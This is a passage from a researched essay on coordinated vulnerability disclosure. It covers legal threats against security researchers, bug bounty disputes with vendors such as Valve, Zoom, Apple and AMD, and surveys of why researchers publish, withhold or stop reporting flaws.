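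Companies replied to 30 of the 38 requests from the professors and to 6 of the 37 from the independent researchers. The analysis of permissions excluded companies that might never have received the request and exchanges that the study team had ended, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Of the remaining companies, 13 of 33 gave the professors permission and 2 of 20 gave the independent researchers permission, a statistically significant difference.

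Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 set conditions. Most wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

The comparison between professors and independents needs care, partly because it depends on only four people. By chance, 15 of the 33 companies in the professors' group had a public disclosure policy, compared with 3 of the 20 in the other group, and companies with a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree. But this is unlikely to explain a gap in replies as wide as 30 out of 38 against 6 out of 37. A more serious limit is that the researchers asked for permission before they had found anything. A company that ignores such a request might still welcome a report of an actual flaw.

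The survey addressed the first claim, that the law wasn't stopping anyone. About half of the respondents had feared legal action, and just over half of those had changed or abandoned a project because of it. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. Only 8% of the 1,369 people invited from security mailing lists completed the survey, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the trade group's position.

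### Protection, with gaps

US law has since become less dangerous for researchers. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, judge that the risks under the older laws are better understood and "in some respects considerably improved". There have been three main changes.

The first concerned section 1201. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from it, allowed some good-faith security research, and has since widened that exemption. But the exemption has to be renewed every three years. It also covers only bypassing a lock, so it doesn't protect someone who distributes a tool for doing so.

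In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorization, because the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. This made it much harder to treat every breach of a website's terms as a crime. The Court did not decide whether a written policy, without any technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

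In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy is not a law, so a later administration could withdraw it. It also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

Private lawsuits are probably now the larger worry. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the US and Britain who had experienced legal risk, and eight professionals who help them. Contract law was by far the most frequent concern, according to a summary by Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*. The three changes do little about licences that prohibit testing. But many threats are evidently bluffs. One lawyer told the interviewers that appearing on a researcher's behalf was often enough to make a vendor drop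 the matter, which helps researchers who can get a lawyer.

Legal protection for researchers in Europe varies by country. Since February 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, under certain conditions. They must report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they may not publish it without the centre's agreement, so they gain protection but lose control over when to publish. Portugal added an exemption for good-faith research to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Britain's Computer Misuse Act still does not clearly distinguish research from malicious hacking, although the government promised in late 2025 to revise it, according to disclose.io's *Above the Parapets*.

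### Do threats produce silence?

In May 2026, after Microsoft alluded to criminal cases in a statement about published zero-days, Katie Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's case for coordinated disclosure in 2010, argued that "non-disclosure is far worse" than publishing a flaw without warning, and that threats from vendors drive researchers to non-disclosure (The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*). The evidence for these two claims differs.

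There is good evidence that threats silence some researchers. In the 2017 survey, one respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade", another destroyed their notes, and a third respondent said that because of a threat, the vendor did nothing and the researchers didn't disclose. Some of the people Park and Thomas interviewed were "stockpiling", or keeping flaws to themselves for fear of the legal consequences. Three said that buyers, some of whom they couldn't identify, had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence. *Above the Parapets* describes stockpiling as happening "at scale", but the study can't support that, because Park and Thomas sought out people with experience of legal risk and did not try to measure how common any response was.

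Other evidence suggests that researchers are harder to intimidate. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, all volunteers, and found that 63% of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work. These results are compatible, since a threat may come too late to stop someone who is ready to publish, while fear of one influences what people choose to work on next.

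Much of the evidence about fear, including the 38% who avoided a target, is about research that people never did. Avoiding research leaves flaws in the product, but it isn't non-disclosure, because nobody has found anything to withhold or sell. The evidence that threats silence people who have already found a flaw comes mostly from individual accounts.

Threats can also push people towards publication. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a thought experiment in which researchers know that if they tell a litigious company about a flaw, a lawsuit will keep them quiet for at least three years. They have no reason to fear a lawsuit if they publish first, so private reporting is their riskiest option. Felten's experience was similar, since Verance's threat came six days after he sent it the paper. Moss warned in 2005 that researchers facing lawsuits would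 either stop telling companies about flaws or post them under false names, and respondents to the 2017 survey described doing both. The clearest effect of threats is that people become less willing to report privately. Whether they then publish or stay silent probably depends on whether they have a lawyer, a supportive employer or a safe way to remain anonymous.

Moussouris's second claim, that silence is worse than publication, depends on whether anyone else finds the flaw. If nobody does, silence harms no one, while publication exposes every user until a patch arrives. But other people do find the same flaws, as Bukys learned when a security firm published one that he had reported three years earlier. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years. An attacker who finds or buys a withheld flaw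 may therefore be able to use it for years against users who have neither a patch nor a warning. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so Moussouris's ranking is a judgement. AI has made it easier to defend by speeding up the search for flaws, since other people are now more likely to find a flaw that one person keeps quiet about.

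## 2009 to 2026: unpaid work, bug bounties and the disputes they created

Researchers whom no vendor had threatened objected instead to doing skilled work for companies that paid them nothing. Under RFPolicy, researchers were supposed to accept credit instead of money, but by 2009 some of the best-known ones no longer would.

### No More Free Bugs

In March 2009 Charlie Miller, Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi launched a campaign called No More Free Bugs at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) explains that they were unwilling to spend time finding flaws and then give them to vendors for free. The title refers to the opposing camp, which thought researchers had a moral obligation to do so.

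Miller took the campaign to the mailing list Dailydave in April. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) argued that vendors would never appreciate or reward work they got for free, and asked researchers to put the campaign's logo on all their conference slides. Another subscriber, Julien Tinnes, asked what harm there was in reporting flaws directly to vendors, and how the public would benefit if everyone sold the flaws instead. Miller replied that he was "all for responsible disclosure" but wanted vendors to reward it. He said more people would then look for flaws and report them, which would benefit the public.

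That makes economic sense, but it doesn't explain why a vendor would start paying for something it was getting free. Miller wondered what would happen if nobody reported a flaw for a year. He suggested that the big vendors contribute to a fund, perhaps held by CERT, to pay independent researchers. Joanna Rutkowska, another researcher, saw no incentive for vendors to contribute. She thought some antivirus makers might pay if half of the researchers who stopped reporting flaws turned to crime.

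Miller admitted that the campaign might not work. He reasoned that if well-meaning researchers stopped reporting flaws while criminals kept looking for them, attackers would exploit more of them and vendors would suffer. The vendors' customers would suffer too. Sebastian Krahmer, who worked for the Linux company SUSE, doubted that most of the work deserved payment. He saw dozens of unimportant advisories every day, some about things he had discarded during his own audits because he thought nobody would be interested.

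### Five days in June

The next dispute was more about speed and respect than money. On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help program of Windows XP that let a malicious web page run commands on a visitor's computer. Microsoft confirmed the same day that it had received his report. On 10 June Ormandy published the details, a working exploit and a temporary fix he had written.

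Ormandy (2010), in *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*, reasoned that attackers had targeted this part of Windows before and might well have studied it already. He also complained about the work private reporting required. He believed Microsoft would have ignored him without a working exploit, and said he would probably have given up before producing one if very clever colleagues hadn't helped. According to Cisco Talos' *Defenders of Faith*, he had first asked Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days.

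By the end of the month, attackers had used the flaw against more than 10,000 machines, as Prince (2010) reported in *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*. That harm was serious, while it was only a possibility that attackers had already known about the flaw. But Microsoft also made the dispute about Ormandy's employer. In *Full-disclosure*, it attributed the release to "one of Google's security researchers", although Ormandy had written that he spoke only for himself. In *Microsoft Wrongly Accusing Google*, mrb objected that Microsoft had even described Ormandy's workaround as Google's.

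Within weeks, an anonymous group calling itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective published a flaw in Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008. (The initials matched those of the Microsoft Security Response Center.) The group cited Microsoft's "hostility toward security researchers", particularly its treatment of Ormandy, and promised to publish everything its members found in their free time, "free from retaliation against us or any inferred employer". Microsoft replied that the flaw only let attackers crash a machine they were already logged on to or running code on. The flaw was minor, but the group's members had given up private reporting because of how Microsoft had treated another researcher.

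Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" later that July, and Katie Moussouris thanked Dai Zovi, among other outsiders, for reviewing the idea. In her post for Microsoft, she wrote that finders could sell a flaw to a service that would report it privately, but Microsoft did not offer to buy any itself. She suggested that if a vendor didn't respond at all, finders first try publishing a limited warning with workarounds and no proof of concept. The new policy was friendlier to people like Ormandy, but their work was still unpaid and they still had no firm date for a patch.

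### What a bounty buys

More vendors began paying for bug reports after 2009. Netscape had offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, and Mozilla had done so since 2004. Google followed in 2010, Facebook in 2011, Microsoft in 2013 and several AI companies from 2023. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running bounty programmes for vendors. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* describes how bounties grew in less than 15 years from a niche idea into a massive business and a legitimate career. It is hard to tell how much No More Free Bugs contributed to this growth, since the first bounties came well before it.

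Bounties suit vendors because they pay only for results. The researcher is not paid for searches that find nothing, reports that the vendor rejects or flaws that somebody else reported a day earlier. Holding out for a better price is also risky. The researcher who wrote the Cisco Talos post had lost several flaws, worth more than $65,000 on the market, because other people reported them first. Some had been in the software for over five years before several people found them within months of each other.

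Vendors also wanted control over publication. The chipmaker AMD ran its bounty through the platform Intigriti, and AMD's terms of September 2025 barred researchers from discussing any vulnerability without the company's prior written consent. Intel's *Bug Bounty Program* contained much the same rule. AMD also required researchers to help test the fix and to give it a perpetual licence to use whatever they sent, and AMD alone decided whether, when and how much to pay. In return, it promised to credit researchers as best it could, and not to sue or report to the police anyone who followed its rules.

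These terms are much stricter than those of ordinary coordinated disclosure, which leaves researchers free to publish. Someone who accepts terms like AMD's gives up that freedom before knowing whether the vendor will accept the report, pay for it or fix the flaw. AMD's promise not to sue covers only people who follow its rules, including the requirement to stay silent, so a researcher who publishes without consent risks losing the legal protection as well as the payment.

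### Out of scope but still secret: Kravets and Valve, 2019

In 2019 Vasily Kravets, an independent researcher in Moscow, found a flaw in Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games. On Windows, the flaw let any other program, including malware, gain administrator privileges. Kravets reported it through HackerOne, which handled reports for Valve. Kravets, quoted in bit-tech's *Valve's Steam hit by privilege escalation zero-day vuln*, wrote that the answer was "not applicable", on the grounds that an attacker would need to be able to place files anywhere on the user's disk.

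According to NDTV, HackerOne told Kravets that Valve didn't intend to fix the flaw, but still forbade him to publish it. A vendor that thinks a flaw isn't worth fixing has little reason to keep it secret, and both CERT/CC and Project Zero consider a finder free to publish after a vendor refuses to fix a flaw.

Kravets published the first flaw on 7 August, according to a Threatpost report copied by Vulners. Valve then released a patch, but another researcher, Xiaoyin Liu, found a way around it. Kravets meanwhile found a second flaw of the same kind and asked HackerOne what to do, because he didn't want a repeat of the first case. He told Vice for *Hacker Drops Steam Zero-Day After Being Banned From Valve Bug Bounty Program* that five days later Valve had banned him from its programme, and that he felt he had no choice but to publish again. He published the second flaw on 20 August.

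This time Valve put fixes for the new flaw and for Liu's workaround into a test version of Steam within hours. It also admitted that turning Kravets away had been a mistake, according to International Business Times' *Valve Rejected Steam Researcher Reporting Google and Microsoft-Encountered Vulnerability*. Valve said it had meant to exclude only cases in which Steam launched malware already on the computer, and that somebody had misread the rule. It rewrote the rule to bring flaws like Kravets's into scope, The Next Web (2019) reported.

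Kravets called the fixes and the new rule "great news", although he was still banned when bit-tech published *Researcher releases second Steam zero-day vuln*. Security Affairs' *Second Steam 0day* reports that Valve hadn't paid him either. Valve had refused to fix the first flaw until Kravets published it, so this case gives little support to Gene Spafford's old doubt about whether publication causes patches.

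### Paid silence: DJI, 2017, and Zoom, 2019

In August 2017 the drone maker DJI announced a bounty of up to $30,000 without publishing full terms. Kevin Finisterre found that DJI's developers had left secret keys in public code, and that the keys gave access to customers' flight logs and identity documents. DJI told him he had earned the full $30,000, then sent him an agreement to sign. Finisterre thought it would restrict what he could say about his work and give him no real protection from a lawsuit. DJI's lawyers had also sent him a letter that mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

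In November Finisterre turned the money down and published an essay about the negotiations, with some of the correspondence. DJI called him a hacker who had refused standard terms despite its attempts to negotiate. It said the terms were meant to protect confidential data and give it time to fix flaws. DJI then published the programme terms that Finisterre had lacked in August.

Jonathan Leitschuh's dispute with Zoom was over confidentiality alone. In March 2019 he told Zoom that any website could put a Mac user into a video call with the camera on. Uninstalling Zoom also left a small web server running that could reinstall the program without asking the user. Leitschuh gave Zoom 90 days before he would publish. Zoom offered him a bounty on the condition that he not publish even after it had fixed the flaw, so he declined.

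He published on 8 July, after the deadline had passed. Zoom at first defended the web server, saying that it saved users a click and that the company knew of no attacks. The next day Zoom reversed itself and released an update that removed the server. Apple then removed the server from Macs automatically. Zoom also promised a public programme for receiving reports. A vendor can reasonably ask for silence while it prepares a patch, but Zoom wanted silence with no end date. A researcher who agrees to that gives up any public record of the work.

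### A fix without a name: Tokarev and Apple, 2021

Denis Tokarev reported four flaws in the iPhone's operating system to Apple between March and May 2021. In July Apple fixed one of them, which had let apps read logs containing personal information, but left it out of the list of security fixes. When Tokarev asked why, Apple apologised, blamed a processing error and promised to list the flaw with its next update, but then released three more updates without doing so.

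Tokarev warned Apple that he would publish unless he got an explanation. Apple didn't reply, so on 23 September he released details and working code for the three remaining flaws. Apple answered about a day later, apologised for the delay and said it was still investigating. In October it fixed another of the flaws, again without mentioning him at first. Late that month it added the July fix to its public list and credited Tokarev.

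Apple's bounty advertised large rewards for flaws of this sort, so money was part of the context. But Apple could have kept its promise about credit by adding a line to a web page, and it had three chances to do so. Tokarev's decision to publish working code for unpatched flaws is harder to defend, because it put every iPhone user at risk to make a complaint about how Apple handled reports, though the flaws could be exploited only if the user first installed a malicious app.

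### A rule reworded: MrBruh and AMD, 2026

In January 2026 a researcher known as MrBruh, annoyed by a window that kept popping up on his new gaming PC, traced it to AMD's automatic updater. The updater downloaded programs over an unencrypted connection and ran them without checking who had made them. Anyone on the same network, or in control of the internet connection, could replace the download with malware.

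He reported this to AMD on 5 February. Intigriti, which did the initial triage, closed the report the same day because AMD's bounty excluded attacks that rely on intercepting a connection. MrBruh (2026), in *The RCE that AMD won’t fix*, published the flaw on 6 February. ("RCE" is remote code execution, the ability to run programs on somebody else's computer.)

The post drew a large audience on the forum Hacker News, and within a day AMD's own security team told him it was still reviewing the report. The team said the post did not appear to comply with the programme's terms and asked him to take it down. He agreed, which he now regrets. AMD then told him it would fix the flaw, give it a CVE number and credit him, but not pay him. *The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix*, MrBruh's follow-up post, quotes the company's messages.

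MrBruh asked whether AMD would follow a schedule such as 90+30. AMD said it would probably need longer because the flaw affected other tools too. After 87 days he wrote again to say he would publish on day 100. AMD asked for more time without giving a date, then two days later agreed to publication on 9 June, 124 days after the report.

MrBruh summed this up as 124 days to add an "s" to "http" in a few web addresses. That is a bit unfair, because AMD (2026) lists three affected products, with fixes dated 13 March, 12 May and 29 May. The first fix came out 36 days after the report and the last after 113, and AMD had been telling the truth about the other tools. It had also promised to keep him informed, but by his account it told him what the fix was only a few days before the embargo ended, and only because he asked. It said the updater now verified signatures, which would show who had made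 a file, but when he checked, he found only a simple checksum, which an attacker can forge.

AMD was probably within its rules in refusing to pay the bounty. Before the report, its terms already limited software bounties to drivers and other programs "required to operate" its products, and it considered the affected tools optional. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies researcher a $10,000 bug bounty after fixing critical auto-updater vulnerability* treated $10,000 as the going rate, but the figure was MrBruh's own estimate. AMD rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, and under its published rates of April 2026, a software flaw with that score earns $5,000.

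AMD had less basis for demanding silence. TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* (2026) reported a finding by the hardware channel Gamers Nexus that AMD had since reworded its terms. The new terms prohibit disclosure without consent even if a report is ineligible for a bounty "or is out of scope". TechSpot concluded that AMD had apparently accused MrBruh of breaking a rule it only introduced later.

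The September 2025 terms already required written consent to disclose any vulnerability, but they didn't mention rejected reports, and they described a submission as a report about a product in scope. MrBruh could reasonably have thought that the terms no longer applied to his report once the programme had closed it. Valve responded to its dispute by accepting more kinds of report, whereas AMD extended its restrictions on disclosure to reports it doesn't accept.

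### What vendors have to read

Vendors have grievances too. A public bounty attracts reports that its rules plainly exclude. AMD received several in the first few days of its public programme, and AMD's *Thank you for your Interest* (2024) asked researchers to check the list of eligible products. Vendors also receive multiple reports of the same flaw. AMD counts several flaws as one if they share a cause and a single change fixes them all, which stops people from collecting several rewards for one mistake. The rule is sensible, but researchers usually can't check whether a report really was a duplicate.

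Some people also use a bounty as cover for extortion. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and kept the breach secret for a year. A jury later convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. A vendor that has seen such a demand may be quick to suspect an honest researcher who asks about payment, as Hewlett-Packard suspected SnoSoft in 2002.

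AI has made the problem of weak reports much worse, because a chatbot can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its bounty had paid out about $100,000 since 2019. Stenberg said that more than 15% of reports used to identify real flaws, but less than 5% did in 2025. Curl's small team still had to read the rest. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in rubbish.

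Good reports can overwhelm a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in open-source software, also paused its payments in 2026. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was now finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. As a result, Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, lost its funding for rewards, though it still accepts reports.

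Not every closure should be attributed to AI. In September 2026 Intel appeared to have suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw and replaced it with a programme that pays nothing. *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) noted that Intel gave no reason.

### The amount or the rules

Bigger bounties probably wouldn't have prevented most of these disputes, which suggests that low pay wasn't the main reason researchers gave up on private reporting. Finisterre walked away from $30,000, and Leitschuh turned down a bounty because of the condition attached to it. Kravets published after Valve refused to fix the flaw he reported, and Tokarev published after Apple broke a promise about credit. In each case, the vendor imposed a condition late, applied a rule badly or didn't do what it had said it would.

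Money was only part of MrBruh's complaint. He was plainly unhappy about it, and pointed out that Google, ASUS, AMD, TP-Link, MSI and others had paid him a total of $0 for his reports. Yet he stayed silent for four months after AMD told him it would not pay. Although AMD had already rejected his report, its promise of a fix and credit was enough to keep him quiet for a while. He eventually lost patience because the embargo had no end date.

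Some researchers have also complained about the amount they are paid. Abdelhamid Naceri published a Windows zero-day in 2021 in protest at Microsoft's reduced payments, though even he was objecting to a change from what he had come to expect. The effect of low pay tends not to show in public disputes. Someone who sells a flaw to a secret buyer because the vendor offers too little has no reason to say so publicly, and someone who takes up better-paid work instead never has a dispute.

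The amount paid therefore probably matters most before a report, when a researcher is deciding whether to look for flaws and whom to offer them to. After that, predictable rules seem to matter more. These are only a handful of cases, all known because the researcher went public, but they suggest that a vendor with little money can still keep researchers reporting privately. It can state its scope clearly, let researchers publish the reports it rejects, set a date for publication and give the credit it promised.

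## 2015 to 2023: what researchers say when asked

Surveys can reach at least some of the researchers who gave up on private reporting without a public dispute. Since 2015, a university team, the companies that run bug bounties and a working group convened by the US government have asked researchers about reporting flaws. The answers are fairly consistent on what annoys researchers, but much less so on why some keep quiet.

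### The 2016 survey

In September 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited companies, researchers and civil society groups to study how people report flaws and how vendors handle the reports. One working group, the Awareness and Adoption Group, ran a survey. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* presents the results. Contributors to the group included Microsoft, CERT/CC, Katie Moussouris and Dino Dai Zovi, one of the founders of No More Free Bugs. According to the security firm Rapid7 (2016), the participants rather than the government wrote the questions, and the survey stayed open until 30 April 2016.

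The group advertised the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and 414 researchers responded. Just over half were in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. About half did research independently. The group said it expected its sample to lean towards people who already had some experience with disclosure.

When asked what they usually did with a flaw, 92% of the researchers chose coordinated disclosure, either directly with the vendor or through a third party. Only 4% usually published without telling the vendor first, and another 4% usually told nobody. Yet more than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline for responding, and a further 20% had seriously considered it. Because so few researchers usually did anything other than coordinate, most of those who had published after a missed deadline were people who normally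 reported privately.

These researchers mainly wanted information from vendors. About 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had resolved the problem, but only 58% had received such a message. Of those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought the vendor should keep to it whatever the circumstances. In return for a report, 70% expected the vendor to stay in touch, 53% expected credit and 15% expected money, while one in five expected nothing. The low figure for money may partly reflect when the survey was done. The group also surveyed vendors, and fewer than one in five of those with well-developed procedures then ran a bounty program.

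When asked why they might hesitate before reporting a flaw, 60% of researchers cited fear of legal action. The report's summary puts this more strongly, as a reason researchers "might not work with a vendor". Since 92% usually did report, many evidently feared legal action but reported flaws anyway.

The questionnaire also shaped the answers. Its list of reasons for hesitating included legal action, an unsupportive employer, misuse of the details by attackers and the time involved. Legal fear came top, but the list left out two of the main alternatives, an unresponsive vendor and the lack of a reward. The only reason respondents could tick for going public was a missed deadline. Anyone who had published in anger over a legal threat or a missing credit had to explain that in a comment box. The group's conclusion that researchers mostly went public out of frustration with vendors' communication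 is plausible, but the form made other answers hard to give.

The group acknowledged another source of confusion, which was that respondents could tick several descriptions of their dealings with vendors. In all, 60.7% called those dealings mostly productive and 54.7% called them mostly frustrating, so at least 15% must have ticked both.

### How bug hunters rank their complaints

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) lessened the problem of ready-made answers by building their list from what security researchers told them. In 2019 they asked 56 bug hunters, people who look for flaws through bounty programmes, to write down everything that attracted them to the work or put them off. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, 16 of which were complaints. They then asked 159 hunters to rate every factor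 on a seven-point scale, and interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

The team analysed the ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only whether a person rated one item above another, not by how much. Each item gets a score, and the chance that a hunter ranks one item above another is the first item's score divided by the sum of the two. Poor responsiveness was the top complaint, at 0.130, and legal threats came second to last, at 0.028. The chance that a hunter considers poor responsiveness the bigger problem is therefore 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.028), or about 82%.

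"Dissatisfaction with responses" came a close second, with 0.120. Akgul and colleagues treat this as a communication problem, but it is also a complaint about money, because they defined it for respondents as getting a lower reward than expected, for example because the programme had downgraded the flaw's severity. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's assessment of a flaw, and five thought companies might trick hunters to avoid paying them. Nine said hunters also contributed to the difficulties, mostly by writing unclear reports.

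Hunters care about legal protection even though they ranked legal threats low. They ranked safe harbor fourth among ten benefits of bug bounties, and six interviewees wouldn't consider a programme without it. Hunters who choose programmes that promise not to sue them will meet few threats. Someone who finds a flaw in a product with no programme has no such promise, and the 2016 survey included many more people in that position.

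Restrictions on publication also ranked low, at 14th of the 16 complaints. Hunters valued reading other people's reports, mainly to learn from them, but few seemed to mind much whether a programme let them publish their own. The way the team recruited respondents may partly explain this result. Most of the 159 probably came from a group of 586 hunters whom the team had contacted because they had already published a report. If someone in Jonathan Leitschuh's position had accepted the money Zoom offered him for permanent silence, he would have been less likely to be invited.

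### Why hackers keep flaws to themselves

HackerOne has asked its members whether they have ever found a flaw and not reported it. It sells vendors a way to receive reports, so it isn't a neutral party. *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020), based on more than 3,150 respondents, gives figures on unreported flaws, then recommends HackerOne's own reporting service.

HackerOne asked again for *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) and its *2023 Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2023). The last four columns of the table give the reasons cited by people who had withheld a flaw, though the 2020 report is loosely worded on this point. A dash means HackerOne gave no figure.

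| Survey | Had kept back a flaw | No channel for reporting | Threatening legal language | Unresponsive company | No bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Nearly two-thirds | 21% | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2021 | 50% | 27% | – | 27% | 19% |
| 2023 | 46% | 45% | 13% | – | – |

Between 2020 and 2023, legal language went from being the most common reason researchers gave for withholding a flaw to a fairly minor one. The law became friendlier to researchers in those years, at least in the US, but that may not explain the whole change. If the share of respondents who had ever withheld a flaw really fell from nearly two-thirds to half in a single year, HackerOne must have surveyed a different mix of people, because anyone who has withheld a flaw once stays in that group. HackerOne's membership was growing fast, and newcomers have had less time to find anything they might withhold.

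The summaries also need checking against the detailed results. In the summary of its 2021 report, HackerOne attributed the entire 50% to unclear reporting processes and bad experiences, but in the detailed results those reasons account for only about half of that 50%.

*Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), from HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, reports that 65% of hackers have withheld a flaw because there was no clear way to report it, based on more than 2,000 responses. As shares of all respondents, HackerOne's figures are lower, at nearly 25% in *The 2018 Hacker Report* (2018), about 14% in both the 2020 and 2021 surveys, and 21% in the 2023 survey. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, because Bugcrowd asked people to say yes or no to a statement that already contained the reason.

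"No channel" is also a vague reason. Bugcrowd suggests that hackers without a clear or trusted channel may stay quiet because they are afraid of being "prosecuted, blamed, or ignored", which covers both fear of legal action and the expectation that nobody will respond. A missing channel doesn't always stop a report. The bounty platform Intigriti found in 2021 that 70% of hackers had discovered a flaw in a system with no disclosure policy, according to PortSwigger's *Ethical hackers frequently report security flaws outside of VDPs*. Of those who reported such flaws by some other route, about two-thirds apparently thought the security team got the message, 12% thought it didn't, and 19% didn't know.

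### Four explanations, three ways of giving up

There are four common explanations for why researchers abandon coordinated disclosure: vendors communicate badly, the work doesn't pay, the law frightens researchers, and only publicity makes vendors act. Researchers can abandon it by publishing a flaw, keeping it to themselves, or no longer looking for flaws. The surveys suggest that different explanations fit different outcomes.

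Poor communication is the best predictor of publication. The 2016 survey supports this despite its narrow choice of answers, because most of those who published after a missed deadline preferred to report privately. The disputes with Valve and Apple followed the same pattern.

Belief in publicity is harder to assess, since none of these surveys asked researchers whether they thought vendors would act without it. The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group did find that many researchers felt strongly that publication was the remedy when a vendor let them down. But if that belief usually drove people to publish, more than 4% of researchers would publish routinely. It seems more likely that researchers come to believe in publicity after a vendor has ignored them. In that case the belief is a result of poor communication and not a separate cause, although a researcher who has been ignored once may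 not wait as long the next time.

Researchers who stay silent do so for more varied reasons. Fear of the law and the lack of a reporting channel appear to be the main ones, and their order depends on the year and the question. The 2017 survey on legal pressure also found people withholding flaws because of threats. Poor communication contributes too. In 2021, 27% of the HackerOne members who had withheld a flaw said the company had been unresponsive or difficult before, so a vendor that ignores one report may never receive the next. Two of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they might not report a potential flaw if they expected an argument over scope. Money matters less here, but 19% of the members who had withheld a flaw in the 2021 survey had done so because the company offered no bounty.

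Poor communication and low pay both predict leaving. Akgul and colleagues first asked bug hunters separately about their reasons for leaving programmes and the difficulties of the work in general, but merged the two lists because the answers overlapped so much. Their ranking of complaints is therefore also a rough ranking of reasons to quit. Similar complaints appear in HackerOne's 2023 survey, where slow responses put off 60% of hackers, limited scope 58%, poor communication 55% and low bounties 48%, while a ban on publication put off only 14%. *Half of Security Professionals Choose Cybersecurity Risk Over Working with Ethical Hackers* (HackerOne, 2023) puts the number of respondents at more than 5,000. In the next *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), low bounties again put off 48%, and 41% said bad reviews from other researchers would keep them away, so a vendor that treats one researcher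 badly can also lose others who have never dealt with it.

For money, there is evidence of what researchers did as well as what they said. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, comparing the 12 weeks before the cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. HackerOne has an interest in persuading customers to pay well, and the report mentions no comparison with programmes that left their bounties unchanged. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, for instance if hunters had already found the easier flaws, though it is hard to explain the halving of critical reports by that alone.

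This can be true even though 85% of hackers told Bugcrowd that reporting a critical flaw was more important than making money from it. Some of them no doubt said so because it sounded respectable, since 74% of the same group named financial gain among their reasons for hacking. But a hunter who stumbles on a critical flaw may well report it for nothing and still not spend a month looking for the next one at half the price. Most of those who leave a programme over pay probably move to one that pays better, so the vendor loses their work but they keep reporting flaws privately.

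### The people who don't answer

These surveys share weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Respondents volunteered, and they described their own motives, sometimes years after the event. Someone who published out of anger may remember it as a principled response to a missed deadline.

The surveys also miss most people who have never reported anything, such as someone who finds one flaw, reads a threatening notice on the company's website and gives up the hobby. HackerOne's 2020 respondents had all submitted at least one valid report through its platform. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part in bounties but couldn't.

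Vendors are also hard to survey. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) describes an attempt to ask 40 companies in Germany how they handle reports. Only eight completed the questionnaire, even after reminders and letters by post. The companies that did not respond may well be the ones that ignore researchers.

There is also no good count of the researchers who were satisfied. HackerOne handled about 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many researchers were satisfied. The 2016 survey can't supply the count either, because its answers overlap. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) offers some evidence from the people who receive reports. In its interviews, 14 maintainers mentioned no bad experience with disclosure, and three had seen someone publish a flaw too early. These numbers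 are very small, but they help balance a history made up of disputes.

The public record can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 researchers each find one flaw. Of these, 940 report it privately and are satisfied with the result. Fifty tell nobody because they fear a lawsuit. The other ten report it, hear nothing for months and publish in anger.

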